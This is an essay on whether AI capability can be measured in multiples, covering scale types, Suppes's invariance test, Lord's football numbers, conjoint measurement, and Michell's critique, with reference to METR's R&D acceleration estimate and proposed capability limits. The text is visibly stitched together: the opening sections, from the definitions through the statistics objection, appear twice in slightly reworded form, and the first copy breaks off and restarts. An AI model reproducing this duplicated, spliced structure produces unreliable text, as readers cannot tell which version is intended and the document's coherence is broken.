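# Whether AI capability can be measured in multiples, and what safety thresholds can mean

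## When "N times more" is a meaningful statement

Measurement theory studies how numbers can represent attributes such as length, temperature or intelligence, and which conclusions those numbers support. Psychologists, philosophers and statisticians developed much of it in the twentieth century, partly because they could not agree whether anyone had ever measured a sensation or a mental ability. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because people say that one system is twice as capable as another, or that progress has doubled.

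"Capability" here means what an AI system can do under stated conditions, such as with particular tools and a set amount of computing time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score on one benchmark is evidence about its capability. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a policy or law requires some action, such as tighter security.

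In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems become, with safeguards before each step up. In ordinary talk, people often call a new model "twice as capable" as the old one.

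A reader can accept all three claims without knowing what observation would show any of them to be false. We can test the claim about length by laying two copies of the short rod end to end beside the long one. Capability has no equally obvious test, so it helps to ask first what kind of numbers each claim requires.

### Scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members ended up arguing over one example, the sone scale of loudness, whose inventors had asked listeners to judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. After years of debate they still disagreed. One member held that any numerical law of sensation was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations means.

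The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, one of the inventors of the sone scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers preserve everything the numbers represent. These changes are usually called permissible transformations.

| Scale | Permissible transformation | What the numbers carry | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
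| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | identity | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any order-preserving change | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a above 0 | order and the relative size of differences | degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a above 0 | all of that, and ratios of the values themselves | length, weight, periods of time |

Mineralogists rank hardness by which mineral scratches which. Replacing the ranks 1, 2, 3 with 1, 4, 9 would preserve all of that information. Thermometer readings give more than order, so squaring them would lose information, but we can still change the size of the degree and move the zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does both, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. For length, we can choose only the unit, because zero length is not a matter of convention.

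Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same scheme to AI measurements. Leaderboard rankings are ordinal, while training time, energy use and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model) are measured on ratio scales. The interval row matters most for claims about progress, and Perrier's example there is a "hypothetical" capability score that a statistical model would infer from test results. Perrier also complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory.

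### The invariance test

The philosopher Patrick Suppes turned the classification into a test for individual sentences. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) notes that "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" has no truth value until someone supplies a unit, whereas "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in any unit of mass. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives the general rule that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it.

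"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and a meaningful statement can be false. For example, "The earth is heavier than the sun" passes the invariance test. Suppes and Zinnes also allow that invariance may be only a necessary condition, so a statement could pass and still be defective in some other way.

The test comes from the representational theory of measurement, whose standard treatise is the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement*, begun by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky in 1971. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) describes the theory as the dominant view and explains it with rigid rods. If we can only lay rods side by side and see which is longer, any numbers that give longer rods larger values will do, and the scale is ordinal. If we can also join rods end to end, and we want the number for the joined rod to equal the sum of the numbers for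 its parts, the assignments that qualify differ only in the unit. The scale type therefore depends on which relations among the objects the numbers have to match, and we can't get a stronger scale just by declaring one. Whether capability has enough structure is a separate empirical question, which involves conjoint measurement and the psychologist Joel Michell's challenge to his own field to show that its attributes are quantities at all.

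Temperature illustrates the test. In Fahrenheit, 20 °C and 10 °C are 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so 20 °C is "twice as hot" as 10 °C only because the Celsius scale puts its zero at the freezing point of water. But if the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C in the morning and from 20 °C to 25 °C in the afternoon, the morning's rise is twice the afternoon's in both Celsius (10 degrees against 5) and Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9).

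Temperature does have a non-arbitrary zero, absolute zero, where the kelvin scale starts. On that scale, 20 °C is about 293 and 10 °C is about 283, so it is meaningful to say that 20 °C is about 3.5 per cent hotter. But it took physics to find that zero, which no one could have found just by reading a household thermometer carefully.

Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, points out that anyone can turn an unambiguous but "meaningless" statement into a meaningful one by writing out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "20 °C is twice as far above the freezing point of water as 10 °C" is true on every temperature scale, but it is a much more modest claim than "20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C", because it only compares distances from a chosen reference point. People make the same kind of statement about AI scores all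 the time, and "this model's score on this benchmark is double that model's" can be true. The problem starts when people leave out the benchmark and still claim the doubling.

### Ratios of levels and ratios of differences

The temperature result holds for interval scales in general, and the algebra is short. Replace each value x with ax + b. The ratio of two levels becomes

(ax₁ + b) / (ax₂ + b),

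which differs from x₁/x₂ unless b is zero or the two levels are equal. The ratio of two differences becomes

[(ax₁ + b) − (ax₂ + b)] / [(ax₃ + b) − (ax₄ + b)] = (x₁ − x₂) / (x₃ − x₄),

because the b's cancel in the subtractions and the a's cancel in the division. Rates behave like differences. A rate of progress is a difference in level divided by a period of time, and going from months to years multiplies every rate by the same number.

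"Twice as capable" is a ratio of levels, so it requires a ratio scale, with a zero of capability that is not an artefact of the test. "Improving twice as fast" is a ratio of rates, which requires only an interval scale. METR's estimate is a ratio of rates, as is the doubled-progress threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases that threshold as a comparison between the present rate of progress and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

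The OpenAI proposal could mean different things depending on the scale used to measure capability. If the scale only ranks systems, a rule can forbid any system more capable than a named one, and the words "how much" add nothing. An interval scale would let the rule limit a distance by comparing it with another, for example by requiring that a system be no further above the best human expert than that expert is above the average person. A limit of "twice as smart as a person" would require a ratio scale.

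An interval scale is still a lot to ask. Suppose a company releases three systems at yearly intervals, each better than the last, and the scores are merely ordinal. Here are three sets of labels that all respect the order:

| Labels | First system | Second system | Third system | Second year's gain against the first year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 | doubled |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | unchanged |
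| C | 60 | 80 | 90 | halved |

An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one row over another, so "progress doubled" is as good as "progress halved", and both claims fail the invariance test. Dividing the scores by a properly measured quantity does not help. Suppes imagines a psychologist who ranks children by test score per year of age. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the older child ranks higher, with 7/12 against 3/7. If the scores are only ordinal, the 3 can be relabelled as a 6, which is still below 7, and then the younger child ranks higher, with 6/7. Rankings by benchmark points per dollar can reverse in the same way when the points are only ordinal.

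Even when a claim that progress doubled passes the test, it is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity measured. Suppose one AI system takes 60 minutes to do a job, its successor takes 30, and the next takes 20. Progress slowed if we measure minutes per job, because the time saved fell from 30 minutes to 10. But the systems do one, two and three jobs an hour, so progress was steady by that measure. Both statements are meaningful, since minutes and jobs per hour are both ratio scales, but they describe different quantities.

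### The objection that statistics do not depend on scale type

Stevens also listed which statistics suit which scale. Means and standard deviations, for example, require at least an interval scale. Many statisticians rejected this, and their favourite argument is a humorous two-page paper, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). In it, a professor sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 of them and complain that theirs are too low. A statistician compares the average of the whole stock (54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0) with the freshmen's average (50.3) and finds that the gap is ten times the typical error for a sample that size. He concludes that someone has almost certainly tampered with the machine. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels and can't be added. The statistician replies that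 the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for. The professor then draws about a billion more samples and finds only two with averages as far out as the freshmen's.

The arithmetic on a nominal scale led to a true and useful conclusion, so scale types seem to be no guide to what one may compute. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) supports this with an example from a statisticians' reception, where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door. The winning ticket was 126. One guest compared it with her own, treating the number as a label, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count. Another guest, with ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, treating the numbers as an order of arrival. All three uses were correct, so the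 scale type depends on the question and cannot be a fixed property of the data.

I think the objection is right about computation, and it leaves the invariance test standing.

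## When "N times more" is a meaningful statement

Measurement theory studies how numbers can represent attributes such as length, temperature or intelligence, and which conclusions about an attribute those numbers support. Psychologists, philosophers and statisticians developed much of it in the twentieth century, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone had ever measured a sensation or a mental ability. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because people say that one system is twice as capable as another, or that progress has doubled.

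"Capability" here means what an AI system can do under stated conditions, such as a given set of tools and amount of computing time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score on one benchmark is evidence about its capability, much as an exam mark is evidence about what a student knows. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a policy or law requires some action, such as tighter security.

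One recent claim comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier. Later in November, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems become, with safeguards before each step up. In ordinary talk, people often call a new model "twice as capable" as the old one.

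Readers can easily accept all of these claims without knowing what observation would show any of them to be false. To check whether one rod is twice as long as another, we can lay two copies of the short rod end to end beside the long one. Capability has no equally obvious procedure, so it helps to ask first what kind of numbers each claim requires.

### Scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members ended up arguing over one example, the sone scale of loudness, which is based on listeners' judgements of how many times louder one tone is than another. After years of debate they still disagreed. One member held that any numerical law of sensation was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations means.

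The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped create the sone scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing anything they represent. Such changes are usually called permissible transformations.

| Scale | Permissible transformation | What the numbers carry | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | identity | numbers on football shirts |
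| Ordinal | any order-preserving change | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a above 0 | order and the relative size of differences | degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a above 0 | all of that, and ratios of the values themselves | length, weight, periods of time |

Mineralogists rank hardness by seeing which mineral scratches which. Replacing the ranks 1, 2, 3 with 1, 4, 9 would lose no information about scratching. A thermometer gives more than order, so squaring its readings would lose information, but we can still change the size of the degree and move the zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does both, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. For length, we can choose only the unit, because zero length is fixed.

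Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same scheme to AI measurements. Leaderboard rankings are ordinal. Training time, energy use and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model) are on ratio scales. The interval row matters most for claims about progress, and Perrier's example there is a "hypothetical" capability score that a statistical model would infer from test results. Perrier also criticizes AI evaluation for rarely engaging with modern measurement theory.

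### The invariance test

The philosopher Patrick Suppes turned the classification into a test for individual sentences. His *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959) compares two statements about the sun. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a unit. "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in grams, pounds and every other unit. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives the general rule that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it.

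"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and a meaningful statement can be false. For example, "The earth is heavier than the sun" is false but passes the invariance test. Suppes and Zinnes also allow that invariance may be only a necessary condition, so a statement could pass the test and still be defective in another way.

The test comes from the representational theory of measurement. Its standard treatise is the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement*, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky began publishing in 1971. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) describes the theory as the dominant one and explains it with rigid rods. If we can only lay rods side by side and see which sticks out, any numbers that give longer rods larger values will do, and the scale is ordinal. If we can also join rods end to end, and want the number for the joined rod to equal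 the sum of the numbers for its parts, far fewer assignments qualify, and they differ only in the unit. The scale type therefore depends on which relations among the objects the numbers have to match, and declaring a scale to be a stronger type doesn't make it one. Whether capability has enough structure for multiples to be meaningful is a separate empirical question. It involves a method called conjoint measurement and the psychologist Joel Michell's challenge to his own field to show that its attributes are quantities at all.

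The claim that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C depends on the Celsius scale putting its zero at the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Ratios between temperature changes, however, are the same on both scales. If the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C in the morning and from 20 °C to 25 °C in the afternoon, the morning's rise is twice the afternoon's, 10 degrees against 5. In Fahrenheit the rises are 18 degrees and 9, and the ratio is still two.

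Temperature does have a non-arbitrary zero, absolute zero. The kelvin scale starts there, and on it 20 °C and 10 °C are about 293 and 283, so it is meaningful to say that 20 °C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than 10 °C. But people needed physics to find that zero, because reading a household thermometer, however carefully, would not have revealed it.

Dzhafarov points out in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that an unambiguous but "meaningless" statement can be made meaningful by writing out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. For example, "20 °C is twice as far above the freezing point of water as 10 °C" is true on every thermometer, though it is a more modest claim, about distance from a chosen reference point. Similarly, "this model's score on this benchmark is double that model's" can be true. Problems start when people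 claim a doubling without naming the benchmark.

### Ratios of levels and ratios of differences

The temperature result holds for interval scales in general, and the algebra is short. Replace each value x with ax + b. The ratio of two levels becomes

(ax₁ + b) / (ax₂ + b),

which differs from x₁/x₂ unless b is zero or the two levels are equal. The ratio of two differences becomes

[(ax₁ + b) − (ax₂ + b)] / [(ax₃ + b) − (ax₄ + b)] = (x₁ − x₂) / (x₃ − x₄),

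because the b's cancel in the subtractions and the a's cancel in the division. Rates behave like differences. A rate of progress is a difference in level divided by a period of time, and going from months to years multiplies every rate by the same number.

"Twice as capable" is a ratio of levels, so it requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no capability and is not an artefact of the test. An interval scale is enough for "improving twice as fast", which is a ratio of rates. METR's estimate and the doubled-progress threshold in Anthropic's safety policy are both ratios of rates. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the threshold as a comparison between the present rate of progress and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

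The OpenAI proposal could set different kinds of limits, depending on the scale used to measure capability. If the numbers only rank systems, a rule can forbid any system more capable than a named one, but it can't specify how much more capable. With an interval scale, the rule could limit one difference by comparing it with another. For example, it could require that a system be no further above the best human expert than that expert is above the average person. A limit of "twice as smart as a person" would require a ratio scale.

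An interval scale is still a lot to ask. Suppose a company releases three systems at yearly intervals, each better than the last, and the scores are merely ordinal. Here are three sets of labels that all respect the order:

| Labels | First system | Second system | Third system | Second gain against the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 | doubled |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | unchanged |
| C | 60 | 80 | 90 | halved |

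On an ordinal scale, any relabeling that preserves order is equally valid, so "progress doubled" is as good as "progress halved", and both fail the invariance test. Dividing the scores by a properly measured quantity does not help. Suppes imagines a psychologist who ranks people's intelligence by test score per year of age. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the older child ranks higher, with 7/12 against 3/7. But if the scores are only ordinal, the 3 can be relabeled as a 6, and the younger child then ranks higher, with 6/7. A ranking by benchmark points per dollar can flip in the same way if the points are only ordinal.

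Even if a measure passes the test, anyone who says that progress doubled has to say what they are measuring. Suppose one AI system takes 60 minutes to do a job, its successor takes 30 and the next takes 20. The time saved shrank from 30 minutes to 10, so progress slowed by that measure. But the systems do one, two and three jobs an hour, so progress in jobs per hour was steady. Both conclusions are meaningful, since minutes and jobs per hour are both on ratio scales, but they are about different quantities.

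### The objection that statistics do not depend on scale type

Stevens also listed which statistics suit which scale. He held that means and standard deviations require at least an interval scale, but conceded that "illegal" averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. Statisticians mostly rejected the restriction, and their favourite argument against it is a two-page humorous piece.

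Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, tells of a professor who sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 of them and complain that theirs are too low. A statistician compares the average of the whole stock (54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0) with the average of the freshmen's numbers (50.3). The gap is ten times the typical sampling error, so someone has almost certainly tampered with the machine. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels and can't be added. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same whatever the numbers stand for. The professor then draws about a billion more samples and finds only two with averages as far from the stock's average as the freshmen's.

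So arithmetic on labels led to a true and useful conclusion. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, add an example from a statisticians' reception, where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door. The winning ticket was 126. One guest checked it against her own, treating the number as a label, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count. A guest with ticket 56 concluded that he had arrived too early to win, treating it as a position in an order. All three inferences were right, so the scale type must depend on the question and cannot be a fixed property of the data.

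The objection is correct about computation, but it does not refute the invariance test. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) argues that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. The numbers are mere labels only in relation to the players, about whom the statistician concluded nothing. A machine's bias towards low numbers has interval structure, because if you draw alternately from two machines, the average of the combined draws lies halfway between their separate averages. An early reply, *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers* (Bennett, 1954), gives an example of a conclusion that would be nonsense, which is that three Bob Smyths make one Joe Faguda because Smyth wears 2 and Faguda wears 6.

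Lord seems to have agreed. In a 1954 follow-up, which hardly anyone cites according to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, he advised researchers who want a scale-independent conclusion about a merely ordinal property to use methods that rely only on order. Velleman and Wilkinson come close to the same view. They say that a conclusion will ultimately require the data to support some type of scale, and that an analyst who has reached a conclusion should check whether the required scale is reasonable to expect.

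The same order of work seems right for AI. Researchers can average benchmark scores, take logarithms and fit curves. But if they conclude that capability or progress doubled, they have to check what must be true of capability for that claim to be meaningful. Completing the calculation doesn't show that it is.

Researchers can also use a score without claiming that it measures an underlying attribute. Hand contrasts the representational theory with an operational one, which aims at prediction and doesn't need to explain the mechanism, just as a person can drive a car well without knowing how it works. An AI score could be useful in this way if, for instance, it predicted which systems can help with a cyberattack. A threshold on that score would be as good as the predictions, but a doubling of the score wouldn't be evidence that anything in the system had doubled.

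## How an attribute is shown to be measurable, and whether AI capability qualifies

Claiming that AI capability or progress has doubled requires first showing that capability has the structure for an interval or ratio scale. There are two classical ways to show this for an attribute. The older one is to combine objects, as when we lay rods end to end. The other dates from 1964 and is for attributes that nobody knows how to combine.

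### Combining objects

Measurement by combining objects goes by the name of extensive measurement. In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder worked out what must be true of an attribute for it to succeed. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, restates the conditions, which for length come to this:

- Two lengths are either equal or differ by an amount that is itself a length.
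- Joining a to b gives the same length as joining b to a.
- When we join three lengths, it makes no difference which two we join first.
- Between any two different lengths there is another.
- The lengths have no gaps. If we divide all of them into a shorter group and a longer group, some length marks the boundary.

Hölder proved that if an attribute meets these conditions, the ratio of any two of its magnitudes is a positive real number, which gives it a ratio scale. Some of the conditions are easy to check with rods. For example, we can swap two rods laid end to end and see whether they still match a third. But nobody can check directly whether there are gaps between the possible lengths. Electrical resistance passes similar checks, because connecting resistors in series adds their resistances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes.

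To do the same for AI, we would need a way of joining two systems so that two equal systems together have exactly twice the capability of one. The simplest way to combine AI systems is to run more copies. Two copies of a customer-service system can answer about twice as many complaints in an hour, but a hundred copies of a system that can't prove a theorem may still fail to prove it. If we judge a group by the hardest task that any member can do, adding an equal system doesn't increase the group's capability the way adding an equal rod doubles the length. If the copies cooperate, the result depends on how they divide the job.

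Repeated attempts can give a ratio scale, but only for one task at a time. Suppose a system solves a task with probability p, its attempts are independent, and someone can recognise a correct answer. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the quantity −ln(1 − p) adds across attempts, and two attempts have exactly twice as much of it as one. If system B solves a certain task 50 per cent of the time and system A solves it 75 per cent of the time, one attempt by A is equivalent to two by B. On another task, B succeeds 10 per cent of the time and A 27.1 per cent, so B needs three attempts to match one by A. If there are also tasks that A sometimes solves and B never does, no number of attempts by B matches one by A on those. The attempts may also not be independent, since a system can make the same mistake every time.

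Longer running time has a similar problem. *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes letting a model compute for longer on a problem as trading compute for performance. Hours and computations are additive, but the resulting performance need not be, because a second hour may finish the job or achieve nothing. Perrier proposes looking for additivity in measures of resource use, which seems the right place for it.

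It may not even be possible to rank AI systems by capability the way rods can be ranked by length. Perrier points out that one system may beat another at some tasks and lose at others, in which case a single scale of capability might not exist.

### Conjoint measurement

An attribute may be measurable even if no operation adds amounts of it together. The British Association committee that argued over the sone scale published its final report in 1940. According to Michell, its members from outside psychology agreed that psychologists were not measuring sensation, because nobody had shown that sensations add. But physicists regard temperature as a quantity, even though pouring together two buckets of water at 20 °C does not make water at 40 °C. Michell argues that the evidence for a quantity can be entirely indirect, as it is for temperature and density.

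In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to get indirect evidence from rankings alone. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two attributes jointly produce an effect that we can rank. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give the example of momentum, which depends on mass and velocity. Suppose we can only tell which of two moving balls has more momentum. If the rankings of many combinations of mass and velocity follow the right pattern, we can construct scales for both attributes without having started with a scale for anything. (Momentum is a product, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum.)

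Test results have the same form, since a person's ability and a question's easiness together determine the chance of success. "Value-added" assessment in schools assumes that equal gains in score represent equal amounts of learning anywhere on the scale. Ballou (2012) argues in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that this requires pupils and questions to form a conjoint additive structure, and that confirming it is difficult. Anyone who compares rates of AI progress on a test-based scale makes the same assumption about models and tasks.

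Here are some invented success rates for three models on three tasks:

| | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Model C | 40% | 70% | 90% |

We want to give each model and each task a number, so that a higher sum of the two always goes with a higher success rate. The method uses only the order of the nine rates, so it works even if the percentages are ordinal.

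The models must first keep the same order on every task, and the tasks the same order for every model. This condition is called single cancellation, and the table satisfies it. A more demanding condition, double cancellation, compares cells on the diagonals. Model A does better on the medium task (30%) than B does on the hard one (20%), and B does better on the easy task (80%) than C does on the medium one (70%). If f stands for the models' numbers and g for the tasks', then

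f(A) + g(medium) > f(B) + g(hard)

f(B) + g(easy) > f(C) + g(medium)

Add the two lines, cancel f(B) and g(medium), which appear on both sides, and the result is

f(A) + g(easy) > f(C) + g(hard).

So A has to do better on the easy task than C does on the hard one. It does, by 60% to 40%.

Suppose that C scores 65% on the hard task instead of 40%. C is still the best model on every task, and every model still does worst on the hard task. But A's 60% on the easy task is now below C's 65% on the hard one, which violates double cancellation. No numbers for the models and tasks can reproduce this order, however we stretch the percentages. C's advantage over the other models is therefore not the same amount on every task, perhaps because its developers trained it on problems like the hard one.

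Even when a table passes, we may not be able to work out how large the gaps between models are. In the original table, the numbers 0, 2 and 4 for the models work with 0, 3 and 6 for the tasks, so the two steps between models are equal. But the same results also fit if the tasks get 0, 4 and 8 and the models get either 0, 3 and 5, with a smaller second step, or 0, 2 and 5, with a larger one. If the models came out a year apart, we could not tell from these results whether progress had sped up. Luce and Tukey's theory adds further conditions to get an interval scale. Roughly, they require models and tasks at suitably spaced levels, and no finite set of results can confirm them outright.

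### Tests on real scores

Real test data are noisy, so a table can violate or satisfy double cancellation by chance. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* describes the earliest attempt to check such conditions for a standard model of test scores. The researchers used the responses of 490 people released on parole and concluded that the data violated the conditions, but they did not account for sampling variability. In 2001 George Karabatsos introduced a Bayesian method that accounts for it. The method estimates the probability of each correct response while requiring the estimates to follow an order the theory allows. Observed success rates that lie too far from those estimates are evidence against an interval scale.

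Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved the method and tried it on simulated answers, where it could distinguish data that met the conditions from data that did not. The results for real tests were mixed. One existing scale had seemed to satisfy the conditions under Karabatsos's version but failed under the improved one. Domingue (2014), in an article of the same title, applied the method to a reading assessment whose makers had designed it to support equal intervals.

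Passing these tests would not have proved that a scale has equal intervals, because single and double cancellation are necessary but not sufficient conditions. A failure may also do little practical harm. Domingue's dissertation simulated the use of test scores to judge schools and educational interventions, and found that the distortions had small effects. However, a standard scoring model systematically compressed the estimates at lower abilities. If AI scales had the same fault, gains by early, weak systems would look too small, and steady progress would look like acceleration. The small effects in the school simulations offer little reassurance here, because claims about AI progress compare systems from very different parts of the scale.

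AI systems are easier to test than children in one respect. A child remembers a question, but researchers can reset an AI system and ask it the same question a thousand times. They can therefore estimate each cell of the table as precisely as their budget allows.

### Michell's challenge and the replies

Michell complains that psychologists mostly never asked whether the attributes they studied were quantities. He separates the scientific task of finding that out from the instrumental task of devising ways to measure them, and says that psychologists went straight to the second. After the 1940 report, they could have admitted that the question was open and looked for tests. Instead they adopted Stevens's definition of measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rule", under which anyone with a scoring rule is already measuring. Michell found 44 books in one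 university's psychology library that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used a definition of this form, and none used anything like the traditional one, which defines measurement as estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. He calls this a "methodological thought disorder", meaning a sustained failure to see facts that are easy to find.

Stevens's defence was operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to apply it. If a listener judges one tone to be half as loud as another, that judgement is what "half as loud" means, and there is no hidden structure to test. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who originated the view, accepted that length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly two different concepts. By the same logic, coding ability as measured by two different benchmarks would be two attributes, and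 nobody could say that a benchmark misrepresents how well a system codes, which people who set safety thresholds need to be able to say. The philosopher Elina Vessonen defends a more moderate operationalism, which she thinks is compatible with a cautious belief in real psychological attributes.

A stronger reply comes from psychologists who believe that abilities exist and cause test results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom and G. J. Mellenbergh argued in 2004 that psychometricians do test whether an attribute is quantitative. Psychometricians assume that it is, build a statistical model of how people will answer, and check the model against the answers. A good fit indirectly supports the assumption.

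This answers Michell in principle, since physicists also rely on indirect evidence. But a good fit is strong evidence only if a false assumption would have produced a bad one, and Domingue's scale passed one version of the test and failed another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis 2026), an essay on AI measurement, also describes a puzzle it credits to Michell. Suppose each task had an exact threshold, so that every model above it always succeeded and every model below it always failed. The results would rank the models and tasks but would not show how far apart they are. In this kind of statistical model, the distances come from inconsistent performance and would disappear if the tests became perfectly precise.

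Lewis suggests that a task with a gradual success curve carries more information than an all-or-nothing one, so perfectly sharp tests would not be better. This holds only if inconsistent success on a task comes from ability and not from some other kind of noise. AI systems differ most from people in this respect, according to Jo and Wilson (2026) in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. Theories of human ability treat errors as random, whereas AI systems' errors shift systematically with the phrasing and formatting of a question, the model's settings and the preceding conversation. Some of the apparent distance between two AI systems may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

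### Theories of capability

Jo and Wilson conclude that evaluators should state what they think capability is before they interpret a score. Most evaluations average the results, which treats every question as equally informative. Others use the results to infer an underlying ability, taking into account how hard each question is. A third approach treats capability as a set of separate skills that a system either has or lacks. On that view, capability is not a quantity, and "twice as capable" could only mean having twice as many skills, a count that depends on how someone lists them.

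To show that the choice matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source language models on eight tasks and analysed the same answers in four ways. The models generally ranked in the same order by average score and by inferred ability. But one model had equal accuracy on two tasks and a higher inferred ability on the one with harder questions. Two skill-based analyses also produced different results for social reasoning. The models scored much higher in the one that included world knowledge as a separate skill, because some of their errors were attributed to a lack of knowledge rather than to poor social reasoning.

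Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" where evaluators would record what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to skills, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under a different theory. One objection is that developers don't need a theory to use benchmarks as quick engineering tools. Jo and Wilson accept such uses but point out that people often reuse the scores later in claims about progress or safety.

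Perrier wants a more formal approach, in which each measurement claim would come with a statement of which systems it covers, what kind of numbers it uses, how the numbers represent the systems, and which transformations leave the meaning unchanged. A reader could then use the listed transformations to apply the invariance test to "capability doubled". Perrier starts from the hypothesis that AI systems have stable underlying attributes, and would count consistent and predictive measurements as evidence for it. The paper is a call for a theory, and it leaves open which type of scale suits each attribute.

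Lewis is more pessimistic and calls his conclusion "a counsel of despair". He thinks existing measures can roughly rank AI systems but cannot show how far apart they are. A score has to track what the test measures, which in turn has to track what we care about. For rankings, both relationships can be approximate. If you beat me on a maths test, you are probably better at maths. But both have to be almost exact for the size of the gap to mean anything. If you score 6 out of 10 and I score 4, that does not make you 50 per cent better at maths.

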